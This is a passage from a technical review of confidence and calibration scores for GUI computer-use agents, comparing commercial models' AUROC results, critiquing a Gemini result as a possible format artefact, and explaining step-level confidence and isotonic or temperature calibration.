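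A user could therefore have computed sequence probability for GPT-5.4's clicks with reasoning turned off. Computing coordinate entropy also requires the probabilities of the alternative tokens. Twenty alternatives would cover all ten digits if the model writes one digit per token, but they would not cover every possible token if a token can hold three digits.

Newer OpenAI models also return token probabilities only when reasoning is set to "none". According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have that setting, so their users cannot get token probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, which OpenAI recommends for precise computer use, still has it, but using it means giving up reasoning before the click, which may reduce accuracy.

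Google offered token log-probabilities and then removed them from Gemini 3 models. Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* describes a setting that returns the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that the feature worked on preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro until requests began to fail with an error. J_Kvt asked on Google's developer forum whether this was a bug, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*. The reply was that the change was intended and that Gemini 3 models no longer return the values.

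Anthropic runs a compatibility layer that lets software written for OpenAI's service call Claude models. According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the layer ignores requests for token probabilities. Most unsupported settings cause no error, so a program that asks for the probabilities may get an answer without them.

### Scores that need only answers

Three of the eight scores that Kumar and colleagues could still compute matter most, because one of the three came first in every test:

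- **Stated number:** the model writes a confidence value in the same answer as its click.
- **Two-step self-assessment:** the model gives its click first and rates it in a separate step.
- **Agreement:** the model locates the target five more times, and the score is the share of those clicks within 50 pixels of the main one.

The other five also measure how much the answers vary, two of them after small changes to the instruction or the screenshot.

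With five extra clicks, agreement can take only six values, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which gives many clicks the same score. Generating the extra clicks also multiplies the cost of each action. The temperature setting normally controls how much repeated answers vary, but OpenAI accepts it only with reasoning turned off. GPT-6 Astra users can repeat a request but cannot choose how random the answers are.

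### Results for three commercial models

The table gives the AUROC of the three main scores. The highest value in each row is also the highest of all eight scores.

| Model and test set | Stated number | Two-step | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.556 | 0.618 | 0.798 |
| GPT-5.4, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.711 | 0.674 | 0.735 |
| GPT-5.4, OSWorld-G | 0.703 | 0.770 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4, UI-Vision | 0.723 | 0.678 | 0.715 |
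| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.524 | 0.648 | 0.508 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.695 | 0.604 | 0.731 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, OSWorld-G | 0.478 | 0.549 | 0.616 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, UI-Vision | 0.516 | 0.520 | 0.651 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-v2 | 0.966 | 0.959 | 0.596 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, ScreenSpot-Pro | 0.817 | 0.856 | 0.732 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OSWorld-G | 0.880 | 0.806 | 0.659 |
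| Gemini 3.1 Pro, UI-Vision | 0.636 | 0.740 | 0.791 |

Agreement has the highest AUROC in six rows, and the other two scores are highest in three rows each. The highest AUROC in each row ranges from 0.616 to 0.966. Across all eight scores, the lowest AUROC is 0.383, which is worse than chance, for the text similarity of Sonnet's answers on ScreenSpot-v2.

These results are weak except for Gemini's. The best score in each row averages 0.709 for GPT-5.4 and Sonnet, while a single probe averaged 0.826 on the open models. The scores' ranking on open models is also a poor predictor of their ranking here, so an operator would have to test them on labelled clicks from the specific model.

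AUROC can also overstate how useful a score is. On ScreenSpot-v2, agreement has an AUROC of 0.798 for GPT-5.4, but using it to choose which clicks to withhold achieved only 19% of the gain from a perfect ranking. On the same test set, scores for open models with AUROCs of about 0.81 achieved almost 60%. Kumar and colleagues do not explain this gap, and it makes the 0.798 hard to rely on.

Combining scores sometimes helps. Kumar and colleagues put pairs of scores, such as agreement and the two-step rating, on a common scale and averaged them. In 10 of 36 trials, the average beat the best single score for that model and test set.

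They also compared stated confidence across types of model. The average AUROC was 0.539 for specialised open agents, 0.597 for general open models and 0.684 for commercial models. They suggest that part of the commercial models' advantage may come from greater capability or a better grasp of their own reliability. But most of that advantage comes from Gemini, without which the commercial average is 0.613, barely above the general open models. The case for better self-knowledge in commercial models therefore depends largely on whether Gemini's numbers can be taken at face value.

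### What Gemini's 0.966 measures

Gemini's result on ScreenSpot-v2 comes from a subset of 300 instructions, 273 of which received a score. The scores, where 1 is the highest risk, fall into two groups:

| Group | Average risk | Clicks | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 0.059 | 125 | 95.2% |
| High risk | 1.000 | 148 | 2.0% |

These percentages correspond to 119 correct clicks in the low-risk group and 3 in the high-risk group. A score that recorded only which group a click belonged to, and ignored every finer difference, would have this AUROC:

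(119 × 145 + ½ × (119 × 6 + 3 × 145)) / (122 × 151) ≈ 0.968

That is almost the reported value, so the whole result comes from a yes-or-no signal. Kumar and colleagues consider the signal genuine and conclude that Gemini's stated confidence is informative on this test set. If so, on 54% of easy consumer screens Gemini clicked despite stating zero confidence that the click would land, and 98% of those clicks missed.

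Kumar and colleagues' notes on answer formats point to another explanation. About half of Gemini's calls left out the confidence number. If the analysis had dropped those items, only about 150 of the 300 would have a score, but 273 do, and more than half of those have the maximum risk. This suggests that a later step of the analysis turned missing numbers into maximum risk, though Kumar and colleagues don't report this. They write that their software recorded the numbers as missing.

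For this to produce an AUROC of 0.966, the missing confidence values would also have to coincide with failed clicks. That could happen if an answer ended early or didn't follow the requested format, because the same fault could spoil both the position and the confidence value. The score would then partly be detecting malformed answers.

Gemini's accuracy fits this reading. It was right on only 44.7% of these screens, while a small open model was right on 95.5%. In the low-risk group, Gemini was right 95.2% of the time, as one would expect from a strong model whose answers came through intact.

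A second format problem probably explains less. In about 10% of the answers that contained a click, Gemini gave x as a fraction and y on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and the software rejected them. The 27 instructions without a score make up 9% of the subset, so they may be the ones with rejected answers, which would then not be in the high-risk group.

Two results count against the format explanation. The two-step rating, which is produced in a separate step, does almost as well at 0.959, although a malformed first answer could have affected it too. On UI-Vision, where Gemini's accuracy is nearly the same at 44.4%, its stated confidence has an AUROC of only 0.636. That AUROC should be much higher if missing numbers always went with failed clicks.

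Kumar and colleagues released the commercial models' responses, so this is easy to check by recomputing the AUROC on only the answers that contain both a readable position and a confidence number. If that leaves mostly the low-risk group, there will be only about six errors, too few to show whether Gemini's confidence scores separate its correct clicks from its incorrect ones. Detecting malformed answers has some value, but ordinary software can detect a missing number and repeat the request.

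### Why Sonnet's confidence looks useless on the same screens

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was about as accurate as Gemini on ScreenSpot-v2, at 45.2%, but its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.524. Taken at face value, these results mean that Gemini's stated confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, while Sonnet's does so barely better than chance.

The errors themselves may differ, however. Agreement among Sonnet's repeated clicks had an AUROC of 0.508, which varied little across random splits of the data. The likely reason is that nearly all its clicks, right or wrong, had the same agreement score. If a model cannot find its target, its clicks are usually more scattered.

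Repeatable misses on easy screens could come from a fault in how positions pass between the model and the test software. Kumar and colleagues shrank screenshots for Sonnet to 1,568 pixels on the longer side and converted its answers back to the original size. With their first prompt, about 10% of its answers gave pixels instead of the requested fractions, and a longer prompt reduced this to about 1%. It is unknown whether a fault of this kind remained on ScreenSpot-v2. If Sonnet picked the right button and the conversion moved the click off it, its high confidence was justified when it wrote the answer, and no self-assessment could have caught the error.

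If these inferences are right, the gap between 0.966 and 0.524 reflects where each model's answers went wrong more than how well each model can estimate its chance of being right. The other test sets give a fairer comparison. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the two stated numbers are closer, at 0.817 for Gemini and 0.695 for Sonnet.

### Single-shot scores and agents that zoom

All these tests were single-shot, without tools. GPT-5.4 scored 36.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro under those conditions. Kumar and colleagues cite 85.4% for the same model when it can use Python to crop and enlarge the screenshot repeatedly. Zooming therefore cuts the number of misses by roughly 77%, from about 1,000 to about 230.

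The errors that zooming removes are probably not typical. Many will involve targets that were too small to make out, and a model may well give low confidence when an icon is blurred. The remaining errors may more often involve clicking a clearly visible but wrong button, and the model could be quite confident in those clicks.

AUROC compares each error with the correct clicks, so the overall value is an average over the errors. Suppose a score has an AUROC of 0.80 against errors caused by small targets and 0.55 against mix-ups between similar buttons. If 77% of errors are of the first kind, then:

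AUROC = 0.77 × 0.80 + 0.23 × 0.55 ≈ 0.74

If zooming removes all the small-target errors and the correct clicks keep about the same scores, the AUROC falls to 0.55. These values are invented, and the AUROC could instead rise, because a model that sees the target clearly may judge its click better. Nobody seems to have measured the same score on the same model with and without zooming.

Calibration will suffer if an operator reuses single-shot data for a zooming agent. A conversion fitted to GPT-5.4's single-shot clicks would predict an average accuracy of about 37%. If the zooming agent's scores had the same distribution, that prediction would be almost 49 percentage points too low, and the operator would withhold many good clicks. Measuring agreement also takes more compute, since each extra sample repeats the whole sequence of crops.

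There appear to be no published tests of action-level confidence on newer commercial models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5. Such tests will need many labelled clicks. At GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro, a subset of 300 instructions would contain about 22 misses. With so few misses, the measured AUROC of a confidence score could easily fall anywhere from 0.63 to 0.87 if its true value were 0.75.

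## Confidence in keystrokes, menu choices and steps of a task

A click is correct if it lands inside the target's bounding box. Typing text, picking items from lists and deciding when a task is finished have no equally simple test. There is also less evidence about confidence in these actions. Some of it comes from web pages and phone screens, but much comes from text games, search agents and command lines, which have no graphical interface.

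### Typed text

In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) found that 11.1% of 14,823 operations by seven phone agents entered or edited text. *Don't Act Blindly* lists accuracy by type of action for nine models on AndroidControl, and all nine were less accurate at typing than at clicking. The best of them, UI-TARS-7B, got 45.3% of clicks and 35.8% of text entries right. An operator who checked a confidence score on clicks alone would probably trust the agent's typing too much.

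As with the digits of a click, the probability of a typed string of n tokens is a product:

P(text) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ after w₁) × … × P(wₙ after all the others)

The product of the token probabilities falls with length even when the model is no less sure of each token. At 0.98 per token, a name of five tokens has a probability of 0.90 and a message of 40 tokens has 0.45. The geometric mean corrects for length, though Lin and colleagues note that such corrections only reduce its effect. Averaging can also hide a low probability on a token that matters, as it does for clicks. If an account number has 19 tokens at 0.99 and one at 0.30, the geometric mean is 0.93. The lowest token probability, here 0.30, is probably a better warning for account numbers and amounts.

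Text also has many acceptable forms. If A is the set of strings that would do the job, the chance that the entry is right is a sum:

P(correct) = Σ P(text), over every text in A

Suppose a form accepts any common date format, and the model gives 0.40 to "5 March 2026", 0.35 to "05/03/2026" and 0.20 to "2026-03-05". Each string has a probability below one half, but the model's total probability for a correct entry is 0.95. It is difficult to decide which actions should be grouped together in this way. Lin and colleagues point out that two sentences are equivalent if they mean the same thing, but two actions are equivalent only if they have the same consequences for the task. For example, "05/03/2026" means 3 May on a computer with American settings, and a password field accepts only one string.

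Test sets usually avoid the problem with a rule based on shared words. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bel*, count typed text as right when its token F1 with the reference text is at least 0.5:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of typed tokens that occur in the reference, and recall is the share of reference tokens that the agent typed. With words as tokens, "Transfer 900 to savings" scores 0.75 against "Transfer 500 to savings" and counts as right, while "NYC" scores zero against "New York City". A confidence score that predicts these labels perfectly would still be a poor guide to whether a payment is correct.

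No GUI study appears to have published a calibration error or AUROC for typed text alone. Cheng and colleagues' phone agent gives a confidence score for both typing and tapping, but their breakdown by action type reports accuracy rather than either measure.

### Choices from a list

When the software can list the available actions, a model can give each option k a score z(k). Softmax then turns the scores into shares of 1, just as it does for tokens:

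P(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σⱼ exp(z(j))

Alternatively, the model can judge each option separately:

s(k) = P("Yes" | task, screen, option k)

*Advancing Mobile GUI Agents* (2025) takes the second approach. Its verifier, a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, scores each candidate action separately on whether it helps with the task, and the agent carries out the one with the highest score. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) instead uses the raw logit of the word "positive" as the score, which can rank the candidates but is not a probability.

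The two formulas give similar numbers when exactly one option works and very different numbers otherwise, as these invented values for a menu of three items show:

| Situation | Shares of 1 | Separate judgements |
|---|---|---|
| One item works | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 |
| Two items work | 0.48, 0.48, 0.04 | 0.95, 0.95, 0.08 |
| No item works | 0.34, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 |

If confidence is divided into shares among the items, an operator who requires 0.9 would block a safe choice whenever two items work. Judging each item separately avoids this, as does stating a separate confidence for each. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026), for example, prompts for three different next actions, each with its own confidence.

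Some systems also turn typing into a choice from a list. In ScopeAct, a large model plans the task and supplies the text, and the software then offers options such as entering "307.01" in the field "Amount". A faster model picks one, or returns control if it cannot proceed. A probability attached to the selected option would measure confidence in entering the text in that field at that moment, but not in the amount itself, which the planner had already chosen.

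The most detailed test of confidence over listed options uses the video game Doom. In *System Switch*, Bailo (2026) gave small decision models a text description of the game and a list of commands, 7.5 on average, and compared their choices with those of a rule-based expert. Kev 9B and the base version of Laya had similar accuracy (0.60 and 0.56) but AUROCs of 0.61 and 0.89. When Bailo shuffled the options, Strands Decider's accuracy fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and Laya's AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.72. Laya's confidence mostly reflected the kind of situation, since its AUROC was 0.52 among questions with the same kind of correct answer.

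There seems to be no comparable test on software menus, where the order is usually fixed and a model's bias toward the top of the list could easily go unnoticed. Shuffling the options before giving them to the model would be a simple way to check for this bias.

### A step joins several decisions

A full step combines a type of action, a target and sometimes text, so its chance of being right is a product of conditional probabilities:

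P(step) = P(type) × P(target, given the type) × P(text, given the type and target)

*Don't Act Blindly* gives the first factor for one phone agent, AgentCPM-GUI-8B, and combines the others:

| Recorded action | Right type | Right details, given the type | Whole step right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 75.8% | 40.6% | 30.8% |
| Typing | 35.6% | 69.1% | 24.6% |

The agent chose the wrong type of action in about 35% of its errors when the recorded action was a click, and in about 85% when it was typing. In most of the failed typing steps, the agent did something other than type, so there would be no typed characters to base a confidence score on. These figures measure accuracy, and nobody seems to have measured confidence in each part of an action separately.

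Fan and colleagues use one probability per step instead of separate factors. Their method, Bel, considers the agent's preferred action and eight sampled ones. It draws each tap as a red circle on a separate copy of the screenshot and asks a separate decision model whether carrying out the action is right. It scores typed text, scrolling and stopping with the same question. Bel replaces the preferred action only if its score is low and another candidate's is clearly higher.

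Across six sets of phone, web and desktop steps, this raised GUI-R1-3B's success rate from 60.7% to 65.4%, compared with 61.5% for a majority vote among the same candidates. It raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a general-purpose model, from 46.7% to 58.8%. The score evidently helps to choose among different kinds of action. However, these results do not establish that a typed string scored 0.8 is correct as often as a tap scored 0.8, which an operator using a single threshold would need.

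### Three labels for the same step

Suppose the task is to save a drawing as a PDF in the project folder. The person who recorded the demonstration opened the File menu, chose Export and picked PDF. An agent opens the File menu, chooses Print, picks "Save as PDF" and saves the file in the wrong folder. Both routes through the menu work, and the agent's only mistake is the folder.

| Agent's step | Matches the demonstration | Productive for the task | Leads to eventual success |
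|---|---|---|---|
| Opens File | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chooses Print | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks "Save as PDF" | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Saves in the wrong folder | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the agent had a confidence of 0.9 in every step, its calibration error would be 0.65 with steps scored against the demonstration, 0.15 with steps scored by productivity and 0.90 with steps scored by eventual success. If the folder had been right, every value in the last column would be 1, but Print would still be an error when scored against the demonstration.

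Matching steps to a demonstration is easy and repeatable, but it can mislabel correct steps when a task has more than one solution. The effect can be large. In *Don't Act Blindly*, all nine models score between 1.2% and 2.8% accuracy on AndroidControl steps that open an app, because most of them click instead, though clicking the app's icon may well open the same app.

Productivity is closest to what an operator wants to know before allowing an action, but someone has to judge it. Eventual success can be measured by testing the final result, without judging individual steps, but good steps then count as failures if a later mistake makes the task fail, and bad steps count as successes if the agent undoes them and completes the task.

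A second correct way to do a task also distorts uncertainty scores that use no labels. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a measure of total uncertainty that adds up the entropy of each turn. If an agent chooses Export half the time and Print the other half, its entropy is the highest possible for two options, even though both choices are correct.

### The Critic Experience Bank

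Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Critic Experience Bank*, estimate productivity before each action. Their critic is the same language model as the agent, called separately to judge the proposed action. Its parameters never change, and any improvement comes from a growing collection of past cases:

1. The agent proposes an action. The software combines the task, a summary of the current state and the action into a search query.
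2. The software retrieves the two most similar productive actions from earlier tasks and the two most similar unproductive ones. It measures similarity by shared words, with rare words counting for more.
3. The critic reads these cases with the current page, the steps so far and a warning if the action repeats a recent one. It then gives a confidence from 0 to 1.
4. When the task ends, a language model reviews the whole attempt five times and labels each step productive or unproductive by majority vote.
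5. The software stores each step with its label, what happened next and the confidence that the critic originally gave.

The stored confidence lets the critic correct recurring errors in its estimates. A record might show that the critic gave 0.9 to clicking "Continue" on a booking form, and that the site then showed an error for a missing date. When the agent proposes the same click on a similar form, the critic can give a lower estimate.

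Three of the four test environments are graphical. Mind2Web has 1,009 recorded web tasks, Mind2Web-Live has 232 tasks on live websites, and AMEX has 1,000 phone tasks. The fourth, InterCode-Bash, is a command line. On the web tasks, the critic reads the page's HTML instead of a screenshot.

The labels cover less than the environments suggest. On Mind2Web, a step counts as right if the agent picks an annotated element and the right type of operation, even if it types the wrong text. AMEX scores only taps. On Mind2Web-Live, every step up to the last checkpoint the agent reaches counts as right, including detours.

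Zeng and colleagues compared the bank with six baselines. Perplexity and mean entropy use the action's token probabilities, and PRO compares the probabilities of five sampled answers. A stated confidence comes from the agent together with its action. For P(True), the critic says whether the action is correct, and the score is its probability for "true". The last baseline has the critic reason before stating a number. These are the calibration errors (ECE) with GPT-5.4:

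| Score | Mind2Web | Mind2Web-Live | AMEX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.707 | 0.440 | 0.233 |
| Mean entropy | 0.710 | 0.424 | 0.211 |
| PRO | 0.205 | 0.301 | 0.694 |
| Stated confidence | 0.500 | 0.528 | 0.216 |
| P(True) | 0.396 | 0.416 | 0.232 |
| Reasoning first | 0.459 | 0.412 | 0.199 |
| Critic Experience Bank | 0.176 | 0.171 | 0.183 |

The bank's errors on the same three sets were 0.319, 0.254 and 0.192 with GPT-4.1, and 0.161, 0.196 and 0.195 with Qwen3-Next. The bank had the lowest error, or tied for it, every time. The comparisons with stated confidence and PRO are loose, because those methods rate actions that they generate themselves. The token scores on Mind2Web-Live are also weaker evidence, because the service returned no token probabilities for 46% of GPT-5.4's calls and the researchers filled the gaps with 0.5.

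An error of 0.17 to 0.18 is still large. GPT-5.4 got 19.4% of its Mind2Web steps right, so a constant confidence of 0.194 would have an ECE of almost zero and a Brier score of 0.156, compared with the bank's 0.206. A constant would also have a better Brier score on Mind2Web-Live, 0.211 compared with 0.225, and about the same score on AMEX. However, choosing the constant requires labelled steps, and the bank doesn't need them. The bank's scores also help distinguish correct steps from incorrect ones, which a constant can't do, with AUROCs of 0.704, 0.764 and 0.776. On AMEX, reasoning first was almost as good, at 0.765.

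Token probabilities did much worse here than for grounding. On Mind2Web, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.340, so the agent's wrong steps tended to have more probable wording than its correct ones. A grounding model's digits give the target's location, but the wording of a web action has little to do with whether the action is a good idea.

Removing the bank of cases raised the calibration error on Mind2Web from 0.176 to 0.318. With cases drawn at random from the bank, the error was 0.218, so about 70% of the bank's improvement did not depend on finding similar cases. Presumably the critic mostly learned that it had been too confident in general. Leaving out the unproductive cases raised the error to 0.241.

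The gains in practice are modest. Withholding the least confident half of the Mind2Web steps raised accuracy on the rest from 19.4% to 28.8%. Zeng and colleagues also simulated a perfect reviewer who corrects the three least confident steps of each task. With the bank's scores, this raised task success from 2.1% to 23.7%. Most of that gain came from having three corrections, since success reached 20.7% even with perplexity, which ranks steps worse than chance.

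The results changed considerably when GPT-5.4 relabelled the steps under a more permissive rule that accepts alternative routes and harmless exploration. On Mind2Web, the share of GPT-5.4's own steps that counted as right rose from 19.4% to 31.7%, and the calibration error of the same scores fell from 0.176 to 0.076. In that case the judge and the critic were the same model, so they may share blind spots. But the error also fell for Qwen3-Next, from 0.161 to 0.094, which suggests that the label was the main cause.

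### Training confidence on the final outcome

In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara avoids step labels altogether. Long tasks allow many valid paths, he argues, so the correctness of a single step is ill-defined. The agent's confidence at step t should instead estimate the chance that the whole attempt succeeds, given the history h so far:

c(t) ≈ P(attempt succeeds | h(t))

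He trained Qwen2.5-7B with a Brier reward at each step, which compares the stated confidence with the outcome of the whole attempt. The model read all three environments as text, without screenshots. ALFWorld and TextWorld are text games, and WebShop is a simulated shopping site.

Training on recorded attempts raised the AUROC for predicting success from 0.517 to 0.681 in ALFWorld, from 0.578 to 0.722 in TextWorld and from 0.462 to 0.850 in WebShop. But a predictor that used only the step number and the length of the agent's output scored higher in ALFWorld (0.787) and TextWorld (0.855), though lower in WebShop (0.799). Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a high step number makes failure more likely regardless of what the agent is doing.

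Hathidara therefore also trained agents through live interaction with ALFWorld and looked at the first three steps, where the step number gives almost no information. The AUROC there rose from 0.689 to between 0.737 and 0.790, depending on the exact reward. Over all steps, the calibration error fell from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Much of that drop came from learning how rare success was. Only 5.7% of steps belonged to successful attempts, and the agents' average confidence fell from 0.475 to between 0.082 and 0.163.

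One test compared successful and failed attempts at the same task. In the first three steps, the AUROC was 0.606 before training and between 0.585 and 0.661 afterwards, with no significant improvement. The agents had learned which tasks they tend to fail, but had not learned to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In TextWorld, the AUROC for the same comparison rose by 0.07.

A score of this kind could help an operator hand difficult tasks to a person early. It is much less useful for deciding whether to allow a particular click, because on a hard task it would be low for both good and bad clicks.

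### Whether early confidence predicts failure

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) asked how early in a task confidence becomes informative. They ran five open models on three sets of difficult research questions. The agents used text tools to search the web and read pages, so these environments are not graphical either.

At the end of an attempt, stated confidence predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no confidence score had an AUROC above 0.60, and at 90% all were still below 0.70. Combining five scores in a trained classifier did not help. At the halfway point, the agents stated an average confidence of 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. Flagging every attempt with confidence below 0.8 at that point would have been right 68% of the time, compared with a base failure rate of 62%.

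Li and colleagues attribute this to changes of direction. An agent's confidence in a line of search is a poor guide to whether its final answer is correct if the agent soon drops that line. On BrowseComp, one of the question sets, agents explicitly abandoned their line of search in 86.8% of attempts, 8.5 times per attempt on average.

Early confidence was more informative on TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, where the halfway AUROC was between 0.655 and 0.781. Commands create and change files, so early mistakes have lasting effects, and the agents changed direction less often. Early confidence is probably moderately informative in graphical software, where an agent can undo some mistakes, such as opening the wrong menu, but not others, such as sending an email. Li and colleagues name desktop control as a setting for future study.

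The type of tool may also affect an agent's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng et al., 2026) found that web search makes agents severely overconfident, whereas running code reduces overconfidence because the result gives definite feedback. A new screenshot after each action also gives feedback, but the agent can misread it.

For research tasks, Li and colleagues recommend letting the agent finish and starting again if its final confidence is low. In their tests, this was more accurate than pausing to rethink midway and took a similar number of steps. On a live computer, the advice applies only if a failed attempt leaves no lasting changes.

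### Why step scores do not multiply

The obvious way to get a confidence for a whole task is to multiply the confidence of its steps. For twenty independent steps at 0.95:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

The calculation is correct only if errors are independent and any error ruins the task. Suppose an agent attempts a twenty-step task twenty times, and any error ruins the attempt. If it opens the wrong customer's record in one attempt and gets every step of that attempt wrong, but makes no errors in the other 19, then each step is right 95% of the time and the task succeeds 95% of the time. If each attempt instead contains exactly one error, at a different step each time, each step is still right 95% of the time but no attempt succeeds. Step accuracies of 95% in such a task are compatible with any success rate from 0 to 95%.

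For two steps with accuracies p₁ and p₂, Lin and colleagues give the effect of the correlation ρ between them:

P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

With both accuracies at 0.95, the result is 0.903 for independent steps and 0.926 for a correlation of 0.5.

Lin and colleagues compared the product of step accuracies with the share of attempts that had no wrong step. They used ALFWorld, where a built-in planner can measure the agent's distance from its goal, and counted a step as right if it did not increase that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, the product over the first 20 steps was 0.490, but 62.2% of attempts had no wrong step by then. Over 50 steps, the product was 0.139 and the share was 27.4%.

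Those products use measured accuracies. Multiplying the agent's own scores introduces another error, usually in the opposite direction. If an agent states 0.95 confidence at each step but is right 90% of the time, the product over twenty independent steps is 0.36, while the true chance of getting all twenty right is 0.12. In a separate test with chains of four questions, Lin and colleagues found that such overconfidence affected the product about ten times as much as correlation did.

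In about 60% of the ALFWorld attempts that contained an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before its first error. Only 10.0% of these attempts succeeded for Qwen3.5-9B and 7.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, mostly because undoing the error used up the 50 steps allowed. The models' confidence was little help in spotting the first error, averaging 0.86 for Qwen3.5-9B and 0.84 for Llama-3.1-8B at that step.

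A valid product does exist. The chance that all T steps are right equals:

P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1) × … × P(step T right, given all the earlier steps)

Each factor depends on what has already happened, so it can't be calculated from a score for the current action alone. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) proposes keeping a single estimate of the probability that the attempt so far contains no critical error, and updating it at every step.

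The simple product can still look useful because it shrinks with every step and long attempts often fail. For Qwen3.5-9B in ALFWorld, it predicted the outcome with an AUROC of 0.732, but a predictor that used only the step number reached 0.755.

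## Turning a score into a probability or an error limit

Most confidence scores rank clicks but don't give the probability that a click is correct. To get that probability, an operator has to convert the score using labelled clicks. An operator who only wants to keep mistakes below a limit can instead use the labelled clicks to choose a score threshold. The evidence on both approaches covers single clicks from the standard test sets.

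### Temperature scaling, logistic scaling and isotonic regression

All three methods learn a curve from score to probability on a calibration set, which is a collection of clicks with known outcomes. Temperature scaling has one adjustable number, the temperature T. It converts a confidence c to log-odds, divides by T and converts the result back:

p = σ(log(c / (1 − c)) / T), where σ is the function that turns a probe's weighted sum into a probability

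A temperature above 1 pulls every confidence toward 0.5, which corrects overconfidence. Logistic scaling, also known as Platt scaling, has two adjustable numbers and accepts any numerical score s, including entropies and distances:

p = σ(a × s + b)

Isotonic regression assumes no particular shape. It sorts the calibration clicks from lowest to highest score and finds the never-decreasing probabilities closest to the outcomes y:

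minimise Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)², subject to p₁ ≤ p₂ ≤ … ≤ pₙ

The agent in the earlier example of 100 clicks is right 75% of the time when its confidence is 0.95 and 50% of the time when it is 0.60. A temperature of 2.7 lowers 0.95 to 0.75 but lowers 0.60 only to 0.54, and no temperature can lower a confidence above 0.5 to 0.5 or less. This is a serious limitation for agents that state high confidence but miss most of their targets. Logistic scaling of the log-odds fits both groups, with a = 0.43 and b = −0.18.

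| Method | Effect on the ranking of clicks | Needs from the calibration set |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | None | Few clicks, but the score must already be a confidence from 0 to 1 |
| Logistic scaling | None if a is positive; reverses it if a is negative | Somewhat more clicks, with both hits and misses |
| Isotonic regression | Keeps the order but creates ties | The most clicks, spread over the whole range of scores |

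Temperature scaling preserves the ranking of clicks only when it is applied to the final confidence. If developers instead divide the token logits by T before the softmax, they can change that ranking. For example, the earlier digit distributions A (two options at 0.5) and B (one at 0.5 and five at 0.1) both have a top probability of 0.5. With T = 2, B's top probability falls to 0.31, while A's stays at 0.5. With T = 0.5, B's rises to 0.83 and A's is still 0.5.

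### An isotonic fit on eight clicks

Here are eight invented clicks with their PACE scores, where values closer to zero mean more confidence:

| PACE score | Outcome | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| −1.9 | Miss | 0 |
| −1.6 | Hit | 0.33 |
| −1.2 | Miss | 0.33 |
| −1.0 | Miss | 0.33 |
| −0.8 | Hit | 0.50 |
| −0.6 | Miss | 0.50 |
| −0.4 | Hit | 1 |
| −0.2 | Hit | 1 |

The procedure first sets each click's probability to its outcome, 0 or 1. Wherever a value is higher than the one after it, the procedure replaces both with their average, and repeats this until no value is out of order. The hit at −1.6 comes before two misses, so all three clicks get a probability of one third. The hit at −0.8 and the miss at −0.6 each get one half.

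A small calibration set is dangerous at the top of the curve, where any new click that scores above −0.4 gets a probability of 1 based on only two hits. The ties also raise AUROC from 0.75 to 0.84 on these eight clicks because some of the tied pairs were in the wrong order. That improvement comes from having seen the outcomes, and on new clicks ties are more likely to lose a little information.

### Calibration errors after isotonic fitting

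Kumar and colleagues fitted their isotonic curves on a fifth of the clicks, which is at most 113 for OSWorld-G. On that test set, several scores based on hidden states still had a calibration error above 0.40 for the less accurate models, far worse than using the agent's hit rate as the confidence for every click.

In each combination, the best-ranking hidden-state score had an error of at most 0.40, so the failures came from weaker scores in the group. This is only mildly reassuring, because 0.40 is a very lenient threshold and the paper does not list the errors below it.

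Kumar and colleagues attribute the problem to scores with extreme values and to small calibration sets. Extreme values are an unlikely cause, because isotonic regression uses only the order of the scores. Another possible cause is reuse of the same clicks, since the paper describes one calibration set for fitting the probes, the distances and the isotonic curves. A distance fitted to 50 correct clicks, each represented by thousands of numbers, can place those 50 close to their own average and almost every new click far away. The isotonic curve would then associate large distances with misses and give nearly all new clicks a probability close to zero. For an agent that hits half its targets, the calibration error would be about 0.5. Developers can avoid this by fitting the score on one half of the labelled clicks and the curve on the other half.

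### How SafeGround measures the spread of ten clicks

An error limit doesn't require a probability for each click. The method in *SafeGround*, published in February 2026, needs only a score that ranks clicks reasonably well, and it gets one by asking the model for the same click ten times:

1. The model generates ten clicks at a temperature of 1.0, which makes its answers vary.
2. The software divides the screen into patches 14 pixels wide and counts the clicks in each.
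3. It drops patches with no more than 30% of the count in the fullest patch, and joins neighbouring patches into regions.
4. It gives each region a score S, the average share of the clicks per patch, and measures how evenly the M regions divide the total.

With p for each region's share of the total score, and S₁ and S₂ for the two highest scores, the uncertainty is:

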